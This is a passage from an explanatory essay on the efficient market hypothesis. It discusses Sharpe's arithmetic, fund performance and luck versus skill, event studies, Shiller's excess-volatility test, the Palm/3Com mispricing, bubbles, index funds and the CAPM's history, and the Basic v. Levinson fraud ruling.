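| Funds that trailed the index | 80% | 80% | 91% | 90% | 95% |

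The scorecard counts a fund that closed or merged as having trailed, whatever its returns were. Only 47.3 per cent of the funds survived all 20 years, so closed or merged funds make up about 53 of the 95 percentage points counted as trailing. Among the survivors, about 11 per cent beat the index. The scorecard's method is still reasonable for someone who had to pick a fund 20 years ago and could not know which would close. An index has no costs, but active funds look poor even beside real index funds. *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that over ten years only 10.5 per cent of active funds in the large-company "blend" category survived and beat their passive rivals.

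### Sharpe's arithmetic

Much of the shortfall would occur in any market, efficient or not, as Sharpe (1991) showed in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*. These results therefore support the efficient market hypothesis less strongly than they seem to.

Suppose all the shares in a market are worth 1,000 billion dollars and return 8 per cent in a year, a gain of 80 billion. Passive investors own 40 per cent of every company, so they receive 32 billion of the gain, which is 8 per cent of their 400 billion in holdings. The remaining 48 billion goes to active investors, who own the other 600 billion and therefore also earn 8 per cent. If passive investing costs 0.1 per cent a year and active investing costs 1 per cent, passive investors keep 7.9 per cent and active investors keep 7 per cent.

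This calculation does not depend on prices being right. If the market were full of obvious errors, and skilled investors with 200 billion of the active money exploited them to earn 14 per cent, they would make 28 billion. The other active investors, who own 400 billion, would share the remaining 20 billion, a return of 5 per cent. Active investors as a group would still earn 8 per cent before costs and 7 after.

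The average active investor's shortfall is not evidence for the efficient market hypothesis, because it would be the same if the hypothesis were badly wrong. In *Embrace Passive Management Already*, Fama says that the case against active management is "a matter of arithmetic, not a hypothesis". Sharpe rebutted the claim that the case for passive investing rests only on "complex and unrealistic theories of equilibrium". A saver can therefore sensibly buy an index fund even if they think share prices are absurd.

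Some findings about mutual funds do not follow from the arithmetic. Mutual funds are only some of the active investors, so as a group they could have done well at the expense of people who pick their own shares. Fama and French found that they did not. This is modest evidence that professionals had no useful advantage over other investors, though the funds' combined holdings were so close to the whole market that they had little chance to show one.

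The arithmetic also fixes only the average return on a dollar, so most funds can trail the market even when the average dollar matches it. If nine of ten equal-sized funds trail the market by 1 percentage point and the tenth beats it by 9, the ten together match the market, though 90 per cent of them have trailed. Similarly, in 2025, according to Ganti, 82.5 per cent of funds in the "large-cap core" category trailed the S&P 500, which returned about 18 per cent. The average fund returned 14.3 per cent, but the average weighted by the money in each fund was 19.7 per cent, because the biggest funds did much better. This difference between the average fund and the average dollar helps explain how 71 per cent of American mutual funds that invest in shares could trail their indexes over ten years even before fees, as Ganti and colleagues report. After fees the figure was 87 per cent.

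Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that Sharpe assumes the market portfolio never changes. But companies issue and buy back shares, and index providers revise their lists, so even passive investors have to trade. Suppose companies in the example issue 10 billion dollars of new shares, and active investors buy them all, then sell 40 per cent of them to index funds at a 5 per cent higher price. The index funds pay an extra 0.2 billion dollars, which adds about 0.03 per cent to the active investors' return. This gain is much smaller than their extra costs of 0.9 per cent, but it would be larger if companies issued more shares or the price rose further before the index funds bought. Pedersen concludes that active managers as a group can be worth a positive fee. Sharpe's unchanging market is an idealisation too, and economists can estimate its error from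 records of share issues and index changes.

### Luck, skill and repeat winners

Sharpe's arithmetic leaves open whether some investors reliably win at the expense of others. If the skilled investors in the example earned 14 per cent year after year, other people could hire them, and the market would not be efficient for anyone who could recognise them.

Luck makes skilled funds hard to recognise. Cochrane points out in his notes on Fama and French's article that the standard error of an average return also measures how widely the average returns of many funds will spread by luck alone. If a fund's unexplained return has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points a year, the standard error of its nine-year average is about 3.3 points. Among 3,000 funds with no skill, nearly 500 would beat the market by an average of more than 3.3 percentage points a year over nine years.

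Fama and French worked out what results luck would produce in a world where every manager had just enough skill to cover costs:

1. They estimated each fund's alpha, or unexplained average return, and subtracted it from the fund's monthly returns. The adjusted returns had an alpha of exactly zero but were otherwise as variable as before.
2. They drew 273 months at random from the period, allowing repeats and using the same months for every fund, and estimated all the alphas again. Any alpha they now found was luck.
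3. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the simulated results with the real ones.

Fama and French divided each fund's alpha by its standard error to make funds comparable. After costs, the fund at the 90th percentile scored 1.01, compared with an average of 1.30 in the simulations. Funds near this rank had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3 per cent a year while they were in the sample, but most had probably just been lucky. Only the top 3 per cent or so did about as well as in the simulations. Fama and French expected low-cost index funds to do about as well in future as this top group.

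Before fees, the real results were more spread out than luck would explain. The fund that beat 95 per cent of the others scored 2.04, against 1.68 in the simulations, and the real results also included more very bad funds than the simulations did. Fama and French estimated that about one fund in six had a true alpha above 1.25 per cent a year before fees. But the standard error for a single fund was typically 3.4 per cent, so they could not tell from the records which funds these were.

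Other researchers find more skill among fund managers or sort funds by skill differently. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated that 75 per cent of funds had an alpha of zero after expenses, meaning their managers had enough skill to cover their costs, and that funds able to do better had almost vanished by 2006. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, showed that Fama and French's method can fail to detect skill even when some funds have large risk-adjusted returns. They also found that a rival method from 2006 detects skill too often.

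Skill may also show up in a fund's size. A manager who earns an alpha of 2 per cent before fees on 100 million dollars makes 2 million, but one who earns 0.5 per cent on 10 billion makes 50 million. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* reports that differences in skill last as long as ten years and that investors give more money to better managers, who then collect more in fees. This fits Fama's view that a good manager will charge enough to absorb her gains, which would leave her clients no better off than in an index fund.

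The simplest check on skill is whether successful funds stay successful. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, reports that only 4.5 per cent of the large-company funds in the top half in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25 per cent expected by chance. But 49 per cent of the top half in 2023 stayed there for the next two years, about twice the 25 per cent expected by chance. And 49 per cent of the funds in the worst quarter over the three years to the end of 2022 were in the best quarter over the next three.

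Coin tosses would not produce such streaks and reversals. The likely cause is that many funds hold similar shares and so rise and fall together. Hundreds of funds then provide only a few independent tests in these rankings, too few to support Ganti and colleagues' conclusion that success tends to be luck. The rankings do show that buying last year's best fund was an unreliable strategy. Studies that adjust for the kinds of shares a fund holds are more informative. A 2009 version of Fama and French's paper, quoted by Evidence Investor, found that winners' success was temporary and had largely disappeared after 1992.

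Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, is harder to reconcile with the efficient market hypothesis. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, its Medallion fund averaged returns of 66 per cent a year before fees and 39 per cent after fees from 1988 to 2018. When The Joe Walker Podcast asked Fama about Renaissance, he said that 10,000 coin tosses will include long runs of heads.

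Luck is not a plausible explanation for Medallion's returns. Even if the standard deviation of its annual return had been 40 percentage points, the standard error of a 31-year average would be only about 7 points. The American market returned about 11 per cent a year, so Medallion's average before fees was more than seven standard errors above the market's. The luckiest of 10,000 unskilled managers would typically be about four standard errors above it. Fama told the podcast that a very small fraction of managers have special information, and Renaissance evidently had some.

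The success of Renaissance's Medallion fund contradicts the claim that nobody can beat the market. It also counts against Jensen's version of the hypothesis, unless finding and exploiting pricing errors cost nearly as much as it earned, which is hard to believe of a fund that returned 39 per cent after very high fees. But the hypothesis was still a good guide for savers, because Renaissance closed the fund to outsiders long ago. Medallion held only about 10 billion dollars, so a 66 per cent gain before fees would be 6.6 billion, or about 0.02 per cent of the value of the American share market in 2018. A fund can make that much from many small, brief pricing errors, so Medallion's profits do not show that prices are far from fundamental value.

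### How quickly prices absorb news

Sharpe's arithmetic has no bearing on how prices respond to an announcement. Economists measure the response with an event study, a method that Fama, Lawrence Fisher, Jensen and Richard Roll made standard in 1969. They examined share splits, in which a company replaces each share with, say, two new ones. A split leaves every shareholder with the same portion of the company, so by itself it should not make anyone richer. Their method had four steps:

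1. For each company, estimate how its shares usually move with the market. Suppose a share's monthly return is usually 0.2 per cent plus 1.2 times the market's return.
2. Predict the share's return for each month around the split. If the market rose 2 per cent, the prediction is 0.2 + 1.2 × 2 = 2.6 per cent.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual return. If the share rose 5.6 per cent, its abnormal return was 3 per cent.
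4. Average the abnormal returns of all the companies in the month of the split, then in the month after it, and so on, and add up the averages over time.

Averaging across many companies tends to cancel out the other news that any one company has in the same month. The study covered 940 splits between 1927 and 1959. In the two and a half years before a split, abnormal returns added up to roughly 33%. Afterwards they were close to zero on average, so investors who bought when the split took effect had missed the gains.

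Companies tend to split their shares after doing well, so the earlier rise was not a reaction to the split. Fama and his colleagues thought investors took a split as a sign that dividends would rise. About 70 per cent of the companies later raised their dividends by more than the market average, and their shares gained slightly more. The shares of the others fell, and the two movements roughly offset each other, as they should if investors had correctly judged the chances of a dividend increase when the split took effect. Monthly data cannot show whether prices took an hour or two weeks to respond, but later studies use daily or shorter intervals.

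Company earnings are a tougher test because they arrive every quarter and a surprise changes what the shares are worth. Ray Ball and Philip Brown found in 1968 that prices continued to drift in the direction of the surprise after the announcement. Fama accepts this, and said in the Chicago Booth Review discussion that the adjustment to earnings is very quick "but not complete" and takes a few more days. He thought the delay was too small to profit from, but said it still shows that the market is not completely efficient. He gives this delay more weight than Thaler's stories about individual mispriced shares.

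The drift used to be larger than his description suggests. In 1989 Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas compared the 10 per cent of companies with the best earnings surprises with the 10 per cent with the worst. Over the 60 trading days after the announcement, shares in the first group did about 4.2 per cent better than shares in the second, after adjusting for company size. The gap was widest among small companies, whose shares cost more to trade, so trading costs could explain some of it. But a delay of nearly three months fits poorly with the claim that prices fully reflect public information.

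The drift has since shrunk. Charles Martineau reported in 2022 that, since 2006, the stock prices of all but the smallest companies had fully reflected earnings surprises on the day of the announcement. If so, the approximation Fama defends describes how prices respond to earnings news much better now than when he first proposed it, perhaps because traders learned about the drift and acted on it.

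Other parts of the same announcements may still take longer to affect prices. In 2023 Vitaly Meursault and colleagues measured surprises from the wording of the calls in which managers discuss their results, without using the earnings figure. Their measure predicted a larger drift than the traditional one, and still did so in recent years, when the drift after the earnings figure was close to zero. Prices now seem to reflect the earnings figure within a day, but investors may need weeks to work out what the managers' remarks imply.

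## How well the model works for judging whether prices are right

A share price can respond correctly to every announcement and still be too high throughout. To judge whether the price is right, economists have to compare it with the share's fundamental value, which depends on future dividends that nobody knows yet. Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, avoided this problem by studying past prices, for which he already knew the later dividends.

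### Shiller's test

Let p be the price of the market at some date, and let p* be the value at that date of the dividends that companies went on to pay, discounted at a constant rate. Investors at the time could not know p*. But if they always require the same return and use all available information, p is their best forecast of it:

p* = p + u

The forecast error, u, must be uncorrelated with the price. If high prices tended to be too high, investors could have improved their forecasts by lowering them. The variance of a sum of two uncorrelated quantities is the sum of their variances, so

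variance of p* = variance of p + variance of u

A variance cannot be negative, so the price cannot vary more than p* does.

Suppose that many firms each have a drug with an even chance of approval. Ignoring interest, a share will be worth 150 dollars after an approval and 50 after a rejection. Trial results then raise the chance to 0.8 for half the firms and lower it to 0.2 for the rest, so their shares trade at 130 and 70 dollars. The standard deviation is 50 dollars for the final values, 30 for the prices and 40 for the errors, and 50² = 30² + 40². Prices vary less than values because investors know only part of what will happen.

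Shiller used the S&P index and its dividends from 1871 to 1979, adjusted for inflation and long-run growth. The standard deviation was 50.1 for the price and 9.0 for p*, so the price varied more than five times as much as the model allows. For the 30 companies in the Dow Jones average of 1928, the ratio was about 13. Dividends fell substantially below their trend in only four years of the Great Depression, which was not enough to justify the fall in share prices from 1929 to 1932. Shiller compared the market to a weather forecaster whose forecasts varied far more than the temperature.

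Critics doubted that a single history could support the comparison. The inequality is certain for the drug firms because it compares many outcomes at one date, whereas Shiller compared one market's price and p* over time. *The Time-Series Variance-Bound Fallacy*, which takes up a 1986 critique by Allan Kleidon, altogether rejects applying the inequality to one market over time. Doing so is easiest to defend if dividends keep returning to a steady trend, as Shiller assumed. If they wander instead, a cut today is a reason to expect permanently lower dividends. When investors require 5 per cent, a share that pays 5 dollars a year is worth 100 dollars. A permanent cut of 50 cents lowers the price to 90 dollars, but a cut lasting one year lowers it by only about 48 cents. If investors feared permanent cuts, some of the price movements that Shiller counted as excessive were reasonable.

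The economist Marjorie Flavin showed in 1983 that in small samples such tests are biased, often severely, toward rejecting efficiency. Because p* changes slowly, even a century of data contains few independent observations of it, and its measured variance tends to be too low. When Flavin corrected for this, much of the evidence of excess volatility disappeared, but her estimates were for interest rates, not shares. For shares, the bias seems too small to explain a gap as large as Shiller's. Stephen LeRoy, who had helped devise one of the first tests, concluded with Christian Gilles in *Econometric Aspects of the Variance-Bounds Tests* (1991) that the statistical significance of the first results was either marginal or impossible to assess.

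Anghel and Caraiani (2021), in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, repeated Shiller's analysis on data from 1963 to 2018 and found that the excess volatility was about a third smaller but still large. Its exact size is doubtful, but Fama accepts that prices vary far more than they could if expected returns were constant. He told the Hoover Institution that this was Shiller's "fundamental insight".

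### Returns that vary over time

Fama rejects the assumption that expected returns are constant. He thinks investors are much more averse to risk in bad times than in good ones, and small changes in the return they require can have large effects on share prices. Suppose a share will pay a dividend of 3 dollars a year from now, and investors expect the dividend to grow by 5 per cent a year for ever. If they require a return of 8 per cent, the share is worth 3 / (0.08 − 0.05) = 100 dollars. If they require 9 per cent, it is worth 75 dollars.

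Shiller had considered this reply in 1981. He pointed out that if required returns can vary without limit, some series of them will fit any prices. He calculated that their standard deviation would have to be at least 4.4 percentage points to explain the actual movements in prices. After an allowance for growth, they would then normally range from about −4 to 13.5 per cent a year, which he thought was very wide.

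Later research found that expected returns do vary a great deal. By rearranging the definition of a return, Cochrane (2013) shows that prices can be high relative to dividends only if people expect faster dividend growth, lower returns, or prices that rise forever without the dividends to support them. Cochrane reports that when prices have been low relative to dividends, returns over the next seven years have reliably been high. In an essay on the 2013 Nobel lectures, Cochrane adds that Shiller's kind of test is mathematically equivalent to forecasting returns in this way, and that varying expected returns fully explain its results.

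Cochrane concludes that prices alone cannot show whether investors had good reason to require such different returns at different times. This is the joint hypothesis problem again, applied to the whole market. For example, a contract that pays a dollar if there is a recession might cost 30 cents. Its buyers may think the chance of a recession is 30 per cent and value a dollar equally in good times and bad. Or they may think the chance is 20 per cent but value a dollar in a recession at $1.50, because they will need it more. If the true chance is 20 per cent, the first group is mistaken and the second is not, yet both pay 30 cents.

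Fama told the Hoover Institution that explaining the volatility by varying discount rates is "almost a tautology", and that neither side has a convincing account of how much variation is rational. He also argues that if prices strayed from value and later returned, price changes over long periods would vary less than changes over short periods imply, and he says the data show no such pattern. But the record is too short to rule out slow corrections. The dispute matters because, as Shiller wrote in 2003, excess volatility suggests that prices may change for no fundamental reason at all.

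### A company worth less than one of its parts

Sometimes investors can check one price against another without knowing what return anyone requires. In March 2000, the computer networking company 3Com owned Palm, which made hand-held computers. 3Com sold about 5 per cent of Palm's shares to the public and said it planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, in a transaction called a spin-off. The owner of each 3Com share would receive 1.525 Palm shares.

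Palm closed at 95.06 dollars on its first day of trading. The owner of one 3Com share was due to receive 1.525 Palm shares, worth 145 dollars, yet a 3Com share closed at 81.81 dollars. Lamont and Thaler (2003) calculate in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* that these prices valued the rest of 3Com at minus 63 dollars a share, or about minus 22 billion dollars in all, although it was profitable and held more than 10 dollars a share in cash and securities.

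A trader could in theory have bought 100 shares of 3Com for $8,181, then borrowed 152.5 Palm shares and sold them for $14,497, collecting the difference of $6,316. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares, she would have used the ones she received to replace those she had borrowed, and she would still have owned her 3Com shares. Newspapers explained the discrepancy the next day, but it lasted for more than two months.

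Palm shares were hard to borrow because few were in public hands and many of the institutions that held them had agreed not to lend them at first. Burton Malkiel, a Princeton economist who defends market efficiency, said in a 2002 debate reported by Knowledge at Wharton that he had tried to sell Palm short but could find no shares to borrow. Short sellers had sold 19 per cent of the publicly issued shares by mid-March and 148 per cent by July. The total can exceed 100 per cent because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it again. The gap between the two companies' prices closed as short selling added to the supply of shares.

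Traders could also bet against Palm with options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. On 17 March, a combination of options that imitated a sale of Palm brought in only about 39 dollars a share, while the shares themselves traded at 55. Betting against Palm was therefore very expensive, and Lamont and Thaler do not think it offered an easy profit. They use the phrase "market efficiency with very wrong prices" for a market where nobody can sell short, so a price could be enormously too high without giving anyone a way to profit from it.

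The cost of short selling explains why traders did not correct Palm's price, but not why anyone paid it. *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* (Cherkes, Jones and Spatt, 2024) offers a rational explanation. Owners of traded Palm shares could lend them for fees of up to 60 per cent a year, whereas 3Com could not lend the Palm shares it held. If a 100-dollar share will earn 28 dollars in fees before the spin-off, its buyer is paying only 72 dollars for Palm itself. The spin-off might also have failed. In 30 per cent of 84 similar cases, the two prices never converged as expected.

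Some investors have to own the shares without lending them. On 21 March Palm closed at 48.38 dollars and 3Com at 64.11. According to Cherkes and colleagues, an investor who didn't lend her shares could rationally have preferred Palm if she valued the rest of 3Com at 4 dollars a share, put the chance of the spin-off at 70 per cent, and expected 57 per cent of the value to be lost if it failed. They concede that outsiders may find these beliefs unreasonable. The first day's prices are even harder to justify. Under their formula, with the other two assumptions unchanged, she would have had to put the chance of the spin-off at only about 20 per cent. Lending fees help explain how the two prices moved together, but they do little to justify buying Palm that day and keeping it without lending it.

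### Prices with no date to meet

The spin-off gave traders a date by which the prices of Palm and 3Com should be consistent, but many other mispriced assets have no such date. A closed-end fund issues a fixed number of shares, which investors trade among themselves, so the share price can differ from the value of the fund's holdings. In the Chicago Booth Review discussion, Thaler described a fund with the ticker symbol CUBA that owned nothing in Cuba, where it could not legally invest. For years, its shares sold for 85 to 90 dollars per 100 dollars of holdings. When President Obama announced that he intended to relax relations with Cuba, that price jumped to 170 dollars, although the value of the holdings had not changed.

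A trader could have bet against the premium by selling the fund short and buying shares like those it held. But the two prices did not have to converge, and the premium might have grown before it shrank. She would also have had to keep borrowing the fund's shares until the premium shrank. Thaler said the premium took about a year to disappear. Fama called it a one-day bubble because he thought most of the premium had gone much sooner.

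Royal Dutch and Shell posed a similar problem on a much larger scale. In 1907 they agreed to divide their combined business 60 to 40, so Royal Dutch's total market value should have been 1.5 times Shell's. Market prices often departed from this ratio. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management bought Shell and sold Royal Dutch short, but it collapsed in 1998, and prices did not return to the ratio until 2001. Thaler told the Wharton audience that a manager who makes such a trade with other people's money may lose his clients before the prices correct. Malkiel thought the case was less simple than Palm's because different national authorities regulated the two shares.

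### The 1987 crash and the word "bubble"

American share prices fell by more than 25 per cent between the close on Thursday 15 October 1987 and the close on the following Monday. Thaler argues that nothing happened in those days to make the world economy worth a quarter less. He adds that two of the largest daily rises in history and three of the largest falls came in the same week. Fama replies that people feared a recession, and that every price looks wrong in hindsight.

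The size of the fall does not by itself show that prices were wrong. In the dividend example, the price falls by 25 per cent if the required return rises by one percentage point or expected growth falls by one point. It is harder to believe that investors had good reason to make such a change over a few days and then keep changing their minds all week. But nobody can measure what it was reasonable to fear, so the crash is weaker evidence of mispricing than Palm.

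The same difficulty affects the search for bubbles. Thaler defines a bubble as a price above any rational valuation. Fama, who said in WNIN's *What's a Bubble* (2013) that the word "drives me nuts", wants a systematic way to predict when a bubble will end, and says that nobody has found one. Gürkaynak surveyed the statistical evidence in *Econometric Tests of Asset Price Bubbles* (2005) and concluded that for each paper that finds a bubble, another fits the data equally well without one.

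Thaler's economy-wide example of mispricing was American house prices, which had long been about 20 times annual rents. They climbed well above that after 2000, fell back after the financial crisis and, as Fama pointed out, later returned to their peak. Fama asked which of these movements was supposed to be the bubble. Thaler admitted he could not prove his case, but noted that buyers expected the largest further gains in the cities where prices had already risen most.

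Fama makes the same point about the shares that people called overpriced in the 1990s, since the market later went higher. However, a price's return to its old level does not show that the old level was right. If investors require 8 per cent a year, a share that pays no dividends should more than triple in 15 years, so one that only gets back to its starting price has done very badly. Fama's definition also depends on whether anyone could have profited, so it would exclude a price that was clearly too high if nobody could tell when it would fall.

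### Buying that brings no news

Prices could also be wrong because they respond to demand, whatever the reason for it. The rise in the prices of shares that joined the S&P 500, which Skrutkowski discusses, may be an example. Any such effect on a single share should be small, because investors can sell it and buy one with similar prospects.

The effect may be much stronger for the market as a whole, which has no close substitute. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, who call this the inelastic markets hypothesis, estimate that a dollar moved into shares raises the market's total value by about 5 dollars. This could happen if funds follow fixed rules. Suppose funds own the entire market, worth 80 dollars, along with 20 dollars of bonds, and must always keep 80 per cent of their money in shares. Someone else buys a dollar's worth of shares from them and pays with a dollar of bonds. The funds now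 have 21 dollars of bonds, so their remaining shares must be worth 84 dollars to make up 80 per cent of their holdings. Including the newcomer's dollar of shares, the market is worth 85 dollars, although no company's prospects have changed. Investors who were free to sell when shares became expensive would reduce the effect.

Jon Hartley, who interviewed Fama for the Hoover Institution in 2025, reached a different conclusion. He studied the large sums that move when an index provider adds a country to an international index or removes it, and found that prices responded little, and mostly briefly. He also noted that rising prices may attract money, so inflows that seem to cause a price rise may be a result of it. His evidence concerns money moving between countries, where substitutes are easier to find, so it does not directly refute an estimate for the whole American market.

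Fama said he did not know the research well and considered the size of the effect an open question. He wanted to know whether it was permanent. If it was temporary, traders could profit from the reversal, but Dimensional, the fund company he advises, had never found strong temporary effects from trading in small companies' shares. He also denied that this was a dispute about efficiency.

He is right that a lasting effect need not give anyone a way to beat the market. But if a dollar can add 5 dollars to the market's value for reasons unconnected with dividends, a company can learn little about its prospects from a rise in share prices. One could still call the new prices right by counting every change in investors' desire to hold shares as a change in the return they require, but then almost no price could be wrong.

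### Curiosities or clean tests

Fama accepts that Palm and the CUBA fund were mispriced, but he calls such cases "curiosity items rather than evidence". Malkiel also called them very small examples. Thaler replies that they are among the few cases in which anyone can compare an asset's price with its value. If these prices are wrong, he sees little reason to trust prices where the comparison is harder. Fama once told him that there were no other cases, but Thaler thinks there are many more.

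Fama also mentioned racetrack betting, a market where results soon show how accurate the prices were. He said the odds predict the results very well. Thaler agreed but noted that a horse at 100 to 1 wins only about one race in 400. Bettors cannot exploit this error by backing favourites, because the track keeps 17 per cent of the money bet.

A list of famous pricing errors will exaggerate how common they are, because people notice a case like Palm for its absurd price. Lamont and Thaler partly avoided this problem by searching for every case between 1995 and 2000 in which a company sold less than 20 per cent of a subsidiary and announced that it would distribute the rest. They found 18 cases. In six, the market clearly valued the rest of the parent company at less than zero, and in three more it may briefly have done so. This method finds only gross errors, since a parent can be far too cheap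 without having a negative value. But all six clear cases involved technology companies during a boom in technology shares.

Shares in the six subsidiaries were also unusually hard to borrow. Lamont and Thaler acknowledge that most shares, especially those of large companies, are easy to sell short. If a shortage of shares to borrow caused the pricing errors, these cases give little reason to doubt the price of a large company. Palm's overpricing also required only enough enthusiasts to hold about $2.5 billion of its shares, a tiny fraction of the whole market's value.

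Thaler's best argument is that these pricing errors should have been the easiest to correct. Anyone could see them, and a trader who bought 3Com and sold Palm short did not have to worry about Palm's prospects. By contrast, a trader who thought all internet shares were too expensive in 1999 could easily borrow most of them to sell short, but had no cheaper version of the same companies to buy and no date by which prices had to fall.

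Economists could make progress by comparing pairs of related assets, some easy to sell short and others not, chosen before anyone looks at their prices. If pricing errors disappeared wherever short selling was cheap, Fama would have good reason to call Palm a curiosity, but if they persisted, Thaler's inference would be much stronger. A correct relative price would still show only that two prices were consistent with each other, since Royal Dutch and Shell could trade at exactly the right ratio while both were 50 per cent too expensive.

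### Within a factor of two

Judging whether prices are approximately right requires a standard for how large an error is acceptable. In 1986 Fischer Black, who helped devise the standard formula for pricing options, proposed calling a market efficient if the price is more than half of value and less than twice value. When Thaler told the Chicago Booth Review audience that this was his definition too, Fama replied that Black "said lots of crazy things".

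The standard is so loose that the CUBA fund meets it even when investors pay 170 dollars for 100 dollars of assets. Palm is a borderline case. After subtracting 3Com's 10 dollars a share in cash and securities, a buyer of 3Com on the first day paid about 47 dollars for each Palm share, and Palm's market price was just over twice that.

Black's margin is less strange given how hard it is to value a share. The 100-dollar share in the dividend example would be worth 200 dollars if its dividends grew by 6.5 per cent a year instead of 5. Few people can forecast long-run dividend growth to within 1.5 percentage points, so a careful investor could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

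An error of that size matters to a company deciding what to build. Suppose investors require a return of 8 per cent but wrongly expect growth of 6.5 per cent, so the share trades at 200 dollars. The company's managers correctly expect growth of 5 per cent. If they trust the price, they will calculate that shareholders will accept a return of 6.5 per cent (3/200 + 5 per cent), and may build a factory that earns 7 per cent, which is less than the 8 per cent shareholders require.

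In the Wharton debate, Malkiel said that this kind of error troubled him most as a defender of efficient markets. He thought internet share prices in the late 1990s had misled companies about the cost of raising money and so caused enormous overinvestment in telecommunications. About 95 per cent of the long-distance optical fibre was unused in 2002. Fama agrees, in hindsight, that money was wasted, but he doesn't agree that investors should have known it at the time.

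## What happens when funds, courts and regulators act on the model

The telecommunications companies of the late 1990s needed share prices to be close to fundamental value, which is the part of the efficient market hypothesis with the weakest evidence. Others who act on the hypothesis need less of it to be true, or a different part of it, so the same pricing error can ruin one of them without harming another.

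### How a pricing model led to index funds

In the 1960s, Wells Fargo's clients typically owned shares in about fifteen companies, which the bank's managers had picked to suit each client. *Contextualist model evaluation* (Vergara-Fernández, Heilmann and Szymanowska, 2023) describes how the capital asset pricing model (CAPM) challenged both picking shares and tailoring the selection to each client. Investors in the model agree about every asset's prospects, so they all hold the same mix of risky assets, which is the whole market. If nobody wanted a company's shares, their price would fall until they were worth including in the mix.

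An investor's attitude to risk affects only how much she puts into that mix. Suppose the safe return is 3 per cent, the market's expected return is 8 per cent, and two investors have 100,000 dollars each. The cautious one might put 40,000 into the market and the rest into government debt, for an expected return of 5 per cent. The bolder one might borrow another 50,000 at 3 per cent and put 150,000 into the market, for an expected return of 10.5 per cent. Both own the same shares in the same proportions.

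In 1964 Wells Fargo hired John McQuown, an engineer by training, to develop quantitative methods of investing. He took on Chicago economists as consultants, and the bank paid for conferences where they presented their research. At the first, in 1969, the participants discussed a test by Fischer Black, Michael Jensen and Myron Scholes, which found that low-beta shares had returned more than the CAPM predicted and high-beta shares less. Strictly, this was evidence against the model, but the consultants concluded that the market contained inefficiencies. For them, Vergara-Fernández and colleagues write, "the world was imperfect, not the model". They proposed a fund that would borrow money to buy low-beta shares.

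Others at the bank objected that this fund would be poorly diversified, and banking law was also an obstacle. Wells Fargo instead offered a fund that held the market, starting in July 1971 with $6 million from the pension fund of Samsonite, the luggage maker. Even this fund departed from the CAPM. It tracked an index that gave every share on the New York Stock Exchange equal weight, whereas investors in the model hold each share in proportion to its total market value. The bank later offered a fund that tracked the S&P 500.

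The model also reached the industry through Arthur D. Little, a consultancy. When regulators proposed to control mutual funds' charges, the funds' trade association hired the firm to show that active managers performed well. The consultants measured performance with tools based on the CAPM, and most of their evidence suggested that the managers did not perform well.

Vergara-Fernández and colleagues argue from this history that philosophers should evaluate a model by its effects on the world as well as its accuracy. They would ask what the model's results contributed to knowledge and how those results challenged the practice of the time. They would then trace how the results reached people who acted on them, and look for ways the model's effects and its accuracy influence each other.

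The CAPM and investment practice have influenced each other. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie observed that as index funds grew, the model's prediction that all investors hold the same portfolio "gradually became less false". The popularity of index funds also helped change what economists mean by the market. In the original model, the market includes bonds, property and every other risky asset, but people now often measure beta against shares alone.

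This approach takes account of effects that a test of predictions would miss. In 1969 the CAPM had done badly in a test but was about to change how people invest. Good effects are not evidence that a model is true, however. Index funds brought what people own closer to what the model predicts, but they did not make its claim about returns more accurate. The case for buying an index fund can now rest on Sharpe's arithmetic, which does not depend on the CAPM. Vergara-Fernández and colleagues deliberately leave open what counts as success, so two people could follow their method and still disagree about whether the CAPM is a good model.

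Index funds might also make prices less informative. In *The Global Financial Crisis and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Ray Ball (2009) accepts that if everyone indexed, the market would stop being efficient, because nobody would be bringing information into prices. He compares this to hair salons. The average salon makes no abnormal profit, but that does not mean all salons should stop cutting hair. The incentive that Grossman and Stiglitz described should also keep some traders doing research.

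The evidence on what has happened is indirect. Martineau's finding that most share prices now reflect earnings surprises on the same day suggests that enough active traders remain to process that kind of news. It does not show how prices would have behaved with fewer index funds. Skrutkowski, however, notes that in the United States the rise in a share's price when it joins an index had grown along with index funds, although none of the studies he lists uses data from after 2005. In one of those studies, Jeffrey Wurgler and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that the best substitutes they could identify for the median share offset only about a quarter of the variance in its daily return. Betting against the rise is therefore risky, which helps explain why traders do not remove the effect.

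A saver who buys an index fund relies only on the claim that she is unlikely to beat the market after costs. She can tolerate large errors in individual prices. Suppose two companies are each worth 100 dollars, but one is priced at 150 and the other at 50. If she buys both, she pays 200 dollars for 200 dollars of value. She misses a chance to profit from the error, but she loses nothing when the prices correct. She is not protected if the whole market is too expensive. If she pays 125 dollars for every 100 dollars of value, she, rather than the fund manager, will lose a fifth of her money when prices return to value.

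### What a court has to believe about prices

People who sue for fraud normally have to show that they relied on a false statement. This is difficult for stock exchange investors, many of whom never read what the company said. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court allowed investors to rely on the market price instead.

The company Basic had made three public statements denying that it was discussing a merger, while it was in fact talking to a company called Combustion. Shareholders who sold in the meantime said that the denials had kept the price down. They sued under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against fraud in share trading. The Court's argument, in the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, runs roughly as follows:

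1. On a well-developed market, the price of a share reflects most public information.
2. An important public lie therefore affects the price.
3. People who trade at the market price rely on its integrity, so a court may presume that they relied on the lie.

The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the dealers who set prices knew about the merger talks, or that the truth had come out before the shareholders sold. It could also show that a particular shareholder knew the price was wrong and sold for some other reason, such as a worry about competition law.

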